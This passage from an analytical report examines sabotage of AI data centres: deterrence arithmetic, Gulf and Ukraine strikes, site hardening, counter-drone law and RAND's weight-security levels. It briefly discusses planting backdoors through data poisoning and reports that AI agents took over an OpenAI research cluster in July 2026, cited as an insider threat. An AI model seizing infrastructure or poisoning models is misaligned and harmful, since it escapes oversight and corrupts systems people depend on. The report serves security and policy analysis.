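delay = *T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*)).

The table assumes that capacity doubles every seven months, the rate at which Epoch AI says the record for a single site has grown.

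| Share of capacity destroyed | Delay |
|---|---|
| 8 per cent | Less than 1 month |
| 45 per cent | 6 months |
| 75 per cent | 14 months |
| 90 per cent | 23 months |

The first row corresponds roughly to losing Colossus 2, which has about 8 per cent of the power capacity at the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers. Its owner would be delayed much longer than the industry as a whole. An attacker would have to destroy nearly half of a country's capacity to cause the six-month delay in Delaney's estimate.

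The formula assumes that growth continues at the same percentage rate after the attack. Recovery would be faster if new chips kept arriving in the same numbers as before, and slower if the attacker struck again or cut off the supply.

A delay may not deter a state that expects to gain a great deal. Suppose a state values success at 100 units and loses 10 units by trying, whether or not it succeeds. It gains on average unless sabotage reduces its chance of success below 10 per cent. If it values success at 1,000 units, sabotage has to reduce the chance below 1 per cent. Sabotage therefore has to be more reliable when a state expects more power from superintelligence. A threat of wider punishment would increase the state's expected losses from trying, but would also make war more likely.

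Rehman and colleagues add that a state which stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even if the state continues. It has to spend money on protection, may choose less dangerous research methods, and reveals its intentions if it refuses to negotiate. These benefits are plausible, but they amount to slowing a race, which is less than the original proposal was meant to achieve.

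Sabotage that compromises a model's integrity could have a more lasting effect. Delaney suggests that China might plant a backdoor in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then hesitate to use it for military purposes. Data poisoning is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor, but even a false claim would be difficult to disprove.

### A model in which both sides grow and degrade

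*AI Sovereignty*, a paper by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, describes sabotage as part of a continuing competition. In its model, two nations each try to increase their own computing, power, water, data and skilled workforce while degrading the other's. Help Net Security reports that the methods include physical attacks, cyber operations, economic pressure, diplomacy and information campaigns. A rival could, for example, amplify local anger about a new data centre and the power and water projects that supply it.

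The model measures AI capability in zettaFLOPS, or billions of trillions of calculations a second. It assumes that a cabinet of 32 GPUs delivers about 128 petaFLOPS, or 4 per GPU. The researchers estimate that New Carlisle has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws 751 megawatts. At 4 petaFLOPS each, those processors would provide about 1.9 zettaFLOPS in theory. An attacker could reduce that to about 1.3 zettaFLOPS, without damaging any chips, by cutting the site's usable power by a third.

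MAIM predicts that the threat of sabotage leads to restraint. In the Maryland and Sandia model, both sides can keep building and sabotaging indefinitely, much like the players in Abecassis's exercises. The model can't show whether restraint or continued sabotage is more likely, because it maps how the resources affect one another without simulating them numerically. Some of its values are assumptions, such as the five frontier models a nation needs to reach a new generation of capability. The researchers have left data poisoning and attacks on the chip supply for later work.

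Real rivals may also be less evenly matched than the two nations in the model. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. A state with few AI data centres has little to fear from attacks on them, so MAIM's threat of mutual sabotage would hardly restrain it.

### What the strikes of 2026 show

The strikes in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia support the premise that states can hit large data centres. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the energy company Constellation, asked in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* who would insure a $20 billion site that a $5,000 drone could destroy. Long-range military drones usually cost more than that, and one drone would rarely destroy a whole site, but an attack still costs a tiny fraction of what the site does.

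Damaged sites can also stay closed for many months, as Amazon's did in Bahrain, but closing a site does not necessarily end the work done there. If Yandex is right that its supercomputers survived and can run elsewhere, the strikes only delayed its work, as Abecassis would expect.

The strikes also weaken one objection to MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that people regarded missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable, but by late 2026 several countries had suffered such attacks. Ukraine hit sites with AI supercomputers inside Russia, a nuclear power, without provoking a nuclear response. But those two countries were already at war, so the attacks were a much smaller escalation than a peacetime strike on an American or Chinese site would be. Delaney similarly expects attacks on American AI sites to seem less outlandish if the United States and China are already fighting over Taiwan.

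The strikes provide little evidence of whether the threat of sabotage deters anyone from building superintelligence, because none is known to have aimed at stopping a leading AI project. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations told Axios that Iran was showing how it could make direct conflict more damaging. Yandex's supercomputers were far from the world's most powerful, and Ukraine was at war with Russia as a whole.

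Iran also threatened a $30 billion data centre in the UAE belonging to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, but did not carry out the threat. Outsiders cannot tell whether Iran was deterred, lacked the means or was bluffing. The threat was part of a war and was not tied to any limit on AI research.

Better evidence would be records showing that a government slowed an AI project because it feared sabotage. Such records may be slow to appear even if MAIM works, because a government that gives in to a threat has good reason to call its decision a safety measure.

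## How data centres are protected, and who must do it

The Stargate data centre that Iran threatened is the first phase of a much larger AI campus in the UAE, and Emirati officials are now redesigning the rest. The redesign relies on the state as well as the operator, because a company can build thicker walls but usually cannot run its own air defences.

### How the UAE is changing its AI campus

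In 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a project to build 5 gigawatts of data centres on one 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi, with G42, an Emirati AI company, in the lead. Officials began reviewing the plan soon after Iran's first attacks, according to six unnamed people cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Four of the six expect the campus to become a network of sites across the country.

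The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster, will stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack. For later phases, officials are considering underground buildings and may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Other likely measures are blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, interceptors against drones and missiles, and equipment that jams drones' radio signals.

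Reuters could not establish how close the officials are to a decision, or how the changes would affect costs and timing. G42 said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review. Both accounts could be right, since most of the changes concern unbuilt phases.

An executive at Khazna, the company building the campus, said in August that the war had caused no delays, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). The executive explained that Khazna had already bought hundreds of pieces of equipment and stored them at the site. The executive had customers to reassure, but the explanation is plausible. A stock of spare transformers and chillers would also shorten repairs after an attack.

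Spreading data centres across several sites limits what one strike can destroy. If the 5 gigawatts are divided equally among ten sites and an attacker disables three, the country loses 1.5 gigawatts. Three hits on a single campus could stop all 5 gigawatts if they disabled a shared substation or cooling plant. But each site needs its own power connection, staff and air defences, and a training run split between distant sites is slower and harder to manage. Dispersal also gives limited protection against a long campaign, as Amazon's customers in Bahrain found when a second zone failed.

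### What protection costs and what it stops

Most published prices for protection come from people who sell or design it, so they are rough guides. John Bekisz, a security consultant, puts advanced security at up to 5 per cent of construction costs, according to Forbes Croatia's *Nakon vojnih ciljeva, oni su sljedeći na meti*. The property company JLL estimates that land, power and buildings cost about $12 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 1-gigawatt site would cost about $12 billion without its chips, and 5 per cent of that is about $600 million.

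Building underground costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice the price of a new building above ground, according to the owner of an American bunker company (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). An underground concrete shelter for an average data centre might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers, roughly $100 million more than building above ground.

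The delay from building underground may matter more than the cost. The same bunker owner expects an underground site to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. If the record for computing capacity at one site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 3.3-fold in a year (2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3). A site designed to match the record but finished a year late would then have only about 30 per cent of the record capacity.

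| Measure | What it helps against | What remains exposed | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers | Intruders and car bombs | Everything from the air | $5–20 million per site |
| Blast-resistant concrete | Near misses and small warheads | Outdoor power and cooling equipment | None found |
| Underground building | Most drones and many missiles | Power lines and cooling equipment at the surface | Over $2,000 per square foot |
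| Drone detection and defence | Small numbers of drones | Ballistic missiles and large attacks | From a few hundred thousand dollars to the low millions |
| Copies in another region | Loss of data and service | The building itself | None found |

Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that copying data to another region is the cheapest way to protect it. For a bank, that is probably the best use of a limited budget. But the owner of an AI site also needs to protect the chips, which a copy of the model's weights does not replace.

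Few existing data centres were designed to withstand air attack. The Arab Gulf States Institute notes that the physical security of Amazon's data centres mainly keeps out intruders. Bekisz told Jones that protection against missiles had not been a top priority, although many sites have blast-proof windows and reinforced doors to protect against bombs on the ground.

Defence against missiles has to come from the state. Jesse Marks, whose argument Jones summarises, notes that Gulf governments have long defended oil refineries and desalination plants, and argues that they should defend data centres too. This seems reasonable for sites that support hospitals or payments. But interceptors are scarce in a war, and a battery that guards a data centre may not be available to guard a city.

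Data centre insurance typically excludes war damage, a specialist at the insurance broker Gallagher told Forbes. Operators can also lose revenue, as Amazon did when it cancelled customers' charges for March 2026 at an estimated cost of $150 million. Operators in a war zone therefore have a strong financial reason to protect their sites, or to build elsewhere, unless a government agrees to share the losses.

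### Why operators may not simply bring down a drone

In the United States, the owner of a data centre may watch for drones but generally may not jam them or shoot them down. The security company Flashpoint explains that the Federal Aviation Administration classifies drones as aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is a federal crime. Jamming breaks Section 333 of the Communications Act, which forbids deliberate interference with licensed radio communications. A jammer strong enough to cut a drone off from its pilot may also block nearby mobile phones or emergency radios.

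Until December 2025, only federal bodies such as the Defense Department and the FBI had explicit authority to stop a drone, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats*. The SAFER SKIES Act then extended that authority to state, local, tribal and territorial police forces and prison authorities, but not to private companies.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes the rules that two federal departments issued in July 2026. Police need one certificate to detect and track threatening drones and another to disable them, and they may use only approved technology. Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority* explains that they must also report every serious intervention to the federal government within 48 hours.

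The law on jamming remains disputed even for police. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in July that certified forces are immune from Section 333 while acting under the new rules. In August CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the commission to reconsider. It argued that Congress had chosen not to exempt the police, and that jamming should begin with a closely monitored trial. The commission accepted comments until the end of September.

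Data centres cannot easily rely on the police to stop drones, because there is so little time to respond. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and appears on radar 5 kilometres away arrives in three minutes. Certified officers would need to be on site already, with their equipment switched on. That is feasible for a football match but expensive for a data centre that needs protection every day of the year.

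The act requires federal agencies to report on whether police can protect critical infrastructure and, if they can't, how its owners might receive some of these powers. Matt McCrann, a former executive at the drone-defence company DroneShield, says rules in the Middle East are already more favourable to private jamming and interception than American ones.

Legal permission would not solve the whole problem. Jamming works on drones that depend on a radio link or satellite navigation, but some can fly without either. A drone hit by an interceptor could injure people where it falls, and a private guard who mistakes a small aeroplane for a drone could kill its pilot. These dangers are a good reason to require training and supervision for anyone who operates the equipment.

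### Attacks by individuals and small groups

Most data centres are far from any war, so their owners are more likely to face arson than a missile strike. In *Media and communications* (2026), Pool Re, the UK's terrorism reinsurer, judges it highly likely that a terrorist attack on a British data centre would come from one person or a small cell using simple means, such as fire or a vehicle. It expects the attacker to target equipment rather than people.

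Pool Re sees a "realistic possibility", which on its scale means a probability of 40 to 54 per cent, that terrorists in Britain could have the intent to attack data centres. This is the probability of intent, not of an attack. Pool Re finished collecting information on 26 January 2026, before the strikes in the Gulf made data centres a more familiar target.

The past cases in its assessment are mostly plots and threats:

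- In 2007 a cell linked to al-Qaeda allegedly planned to infiltrate a London internet hub, possibly to blow it up.
- In 2013 snipers disabled 17 transformers at a substation in San Jose that supplied Silicon Valley.
- In 2021 an American court sentenced a man to ten years in prison for planning to bomb an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He had tried to get the explosives from an undercover FBI officer.
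- In 2025 American prosecutors charged a man with terrorism for allegedly threatening to burn down a data centre in Memphis, which reportedly belonged to Musk's AI company.

Of the incidents listed, only the sniper attack caused physical damage, and it hit the electricity supply rather than a data centre. The list also includes a white supremacist's plot against Maryland's power grid. Substations and lines outside a data centre's fence are harder to guard than the servers inside. According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), some operators now build their own substations, which would let them extend their security to that equipment.

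People may be in more danger than Pool Re's assessment suggests. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* relays a local news report from spring 2026 that someone shot at the house of an Indianapolis city councillor who had voted for a data centre, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Fences and guards at a data centre do not protect the officials who approve it.

Staff can also pose a threat. Pool Re warns that an employee could let an attacker in, or use their access to a shared building to reach or damage another company's data. The usual precautions are to vet staff, record who enters each room and require two people for the most sensitive work. These cost much less than a bunker and would probably prevent more of the attacks that Pool Re considers likely.

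### When monitoring reaches lawful protest

American authorities have begun to look for attackers among people who oppose AI and data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'* relays WIRED's reporting on leaked documents from federal, state and local agencies. A New York intelligence bureau wrote that protests over AI in the next five years could turn into unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". An intelligence-sharing centre in Pennsylvania warned that hostile states, criminals or environmental extremists might attack data centres.

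The documents reportedly group together several ideologies, ordinary concerns about technology and even social media trolling. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the civil rights organisation NAACP Legal Defense Fund, objects that agencies have long treated protest and strong opinions as early signs of violence. He calls reports of suspicious activity "incredibly unreliable" because they often describe vague or innocent behaviour and let officers see what they expect to see.

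His objection is hard to dismiss, because opposition is common and violence is rare. Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre near their home, often because of electricity prices, water use or noise. Suppose 100,000 people attend protests and hearings, ten of them plan violence, and monitoring flags nine of those ten along with 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 1,000 peaceful people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be dangerous. The others might stop attending hearings if they learned of the monitoring.

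The shooting in Indianapolis and the plot in Virginia show that police have real threats to look for. But the Virginia suspect was trying to obtain a bomb, which is a much better reason to investigate someone than an opinion about data centres. Pool Re distinguishes violence from opposition more carefully than the leaked documents seem to. It expects that non-violent activists might protest at British data centres over the sites' environmental impact, and considers it highly unlikely that anyone would classify such protests as terrorism.

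### RAND's five security levels

Fences and police do not stop someone who steals or alters a model over a network. A thief who steals a model's weights could run the model without paying to train it. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for the weights of advanced models, each defined by the most capable attacker that a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
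|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

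At RAND's lower security levels, a developer follows the normal good practice of a careful company. Level 3 requires fewer copies of the weights and fewer people with access to them. The highest levels add hardware that keeps weights encrypted while the chips use them, and networks with no connection to the internet. RAND judged that developers would need help from national security agencies and years of work to reach level 5.

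The levels rate protection against theft, but some of the same measures also make sabotage harder. If only five engineers can open the files that contain the weights, fewer people can change them. An intern who cannot reach other teams' systems can neither steal from those teams nor disrupt their training runs. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that theft can also aid sabotage, because a rival who has stolen a developer's training methods can plan better-informed attacks on its work.

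Other measures work in only one direction. If a developer limited all outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, a thief would need about nine days to send out a model of one terabyte (8 trillion bits), and monitoring staff would have a good chance of noticing. The limit would not stop the 250 poisoned documents from the experiment by Souly and colleagues, which contain perhaps 1.7 megabytes of text, because they arrive with the incoming training data. Similarly, an intruder who cannot read an encrypted file may still be able to delete it.

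A developer could therefore reach a high level of security against theft and still train on poisoned data, lose its cooling or suffer a drone strike. To protect integrity as well, it needs records of where its data came from, controls on changes to its code and digital signatures on its finished models.

### From model weights to whole sites

Later proposals cover more than the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a site that protects the secrecy and integrity of weights, algorithms and users' data. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. It also uses formal verification to prove mathematically that exchanges between the parts follow their specification.

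Such a site has limited connections, fixed software and few people with physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and trials, and says operators could build one now with proven technology. These restrictions make it a poor fit for a busy commercial chatbot. It would suit training even less, because engineers constantly change the software and bring in enormous amounts of data.

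*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a security standard for AI data centres. It would begin with current best practice and become stricter in phases, until it protected against sophisticated state attackers. Governments could then require a certain level of security before they bought computing from a site or allowed chips to be exported to it. Insurers and customers could also use the standard to compare operators, who now mostly describe their own security. IAPS wants governments to fund defences that companies neglect, such as secure hardware supply chains and protection against side channels, which are unintended signals, such as a chip's power use or radio emissions, that reveal its data.

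The talk published by FAR.AI adds that developers should treat AI systems inside a data centre as a new type of insider threat. The agents that took over one of OpenAI's research clusters in July 2026 are an example. Because they were already inside, defences designed only to keep outsiders away from the weights would have missed them.

### The Gladstone assessment of American sites

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) assesses how well American AI sites would withstand a hostile state. It covers buildings, hardware and software suppliers, energy, staff, cybersecurity and control of the AI systems. Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, which advises on the security risks of AI.

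They describe a sabotage attack that would cost as little as $20,000 and could close a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, according to Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. A criminal group at RAND's level 3 could easily afford it. Yet a site could meet RAND's standard for that level and remain vulnerable, because the levels do not measure resistance to this type of attack.

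The long closure is plausible, since Amazon still had damaged sites out of service in the Gulf more than six months after the first strikes. The price is harder to assess, because the public version of the assessment omits the details of the attack. Omitting them is sensible, since they might help an attacker, but independent engineers cannot test the claim without them. Readers cannot even tell how much text is missing, because Harris and Harris randomised the length of the blacked-out passages. No public case matches the attack they describe.

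They also warn that China makes many of the generators, transformers and other parts a damaged site would need, and might delay shipments. They expect longer delivery times to be a sign that China is diverting components to its own projects. That sign would be ambiguous, because delivery times for large transformers had already lengthened for ordinary commercial reasons. The dependence is a weakness whatever China intends, but an operator can reduce it by keeping spares or finding suppliers elsewhere.

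### Legal duties in Britain, the EU and the United States

Until recently, data centre owners mostly decided for themselves how much security to provide. Governments are now setting rules, though a company's duties depend heavily on where its site is and whom it serves.

| Measure | Who must do what | Integrity of data and models |
|---|---|---|
| UK designation, 2024 | The government supports operators and coordinates the response to emergencies | No duty on operators |
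| UK cyber-security bill, as introduced in 2025 | Operators of larger sites manage risks and report serious incidents | Covers data in the operator's systems; no specific rules for models |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Cloud and data centre companies manage risks and report serious incidents | Covers data in the company's systems; no specific rules for models |
| US proposal, August 2026 | The government would name AI a critical sector and choose a lead agency | Would include models, but creates no duty by itself |

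The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside sectors such as energy and water. The designation gave operators closer contact with the security services and priority in a crisis, but did not oblige them to do anything.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would cover data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators would have to take proportionate measures against risks to their systems, report serious incidents within 24 hours, and submit a fuller report within 72 hours. In April 2026 Bloomberg Government described Britain as still weighing such requirements.

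**The EU.** The NIS2 directive of 2022 gave member states until October 2024 to pass similar duties into national law, and many were late. It covers cloud companies and companies that sell data centre services, generally if they are at least medium-sized. Their security measures must cover business continuity, access control, checks on suppliers and physical dangers such as fire. Managers must approve the measures and can be held liable. After a serious incident, companies must send a warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours and a final report a month later. A data centre that a company runs only for itself does not count as a data centre service, so an AI developer that trains only in its own buildings might fall outside this part of the directive.

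Both laws define security to include the integrity and confidentiality of data as well as its availability. If an intruder alters files on a cloud company's servers, the company may have to report it even though everything still works. But if a customer uploads a model already corrupted by poisoned data, the company has no incident to report, because it stores the model exactly as it was uploaded. A company that rents out only space, power and cooling knows even less about what its tenants run. The head of Salute, which provides services to data centres, told Bloomberg Government that companies like his build the road but do not control the vehicles on it.

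The developer therefore has to be responsible for the model itself. The EU's AI Act partly establishes this by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure both the model and its physical infrastructure.

**The United States.** American companies must report some incidents under state data-breach laws and federal rules for listed companies. As of April 2026, the Trump administration had not signalled that it wanted security requirements specific to data centres. The cybersecurity agency CISA had planned to study how a failure at a data centre could spread to sectors such as healthcare, but a partial government shutdown halted the work.

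In August 2026 Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed in a report that the US government make AI the country's seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Johnson (2026) writes in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the report defines the sector broadly, from chips and data centres to model weights and the systems for testing models. Kelly and Maksimov argue that many services rely on a handful of models, so a single attack could affect several sectors at once.

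The designation would give companies access to federal help, often free, including threat intelligence and support after an attack. Unlike the British designation, it would cover models as well as buildings. But a developer could accept this help and still release a model without checking its training data, unless Congress or a regulator required such checks.

Matt Hayden, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Johnson that he expects the government to treat the leading models as critical infrastructure one day, perhaps within the existing information technology sector. He also expects federal departments to fight over which would be in charge.
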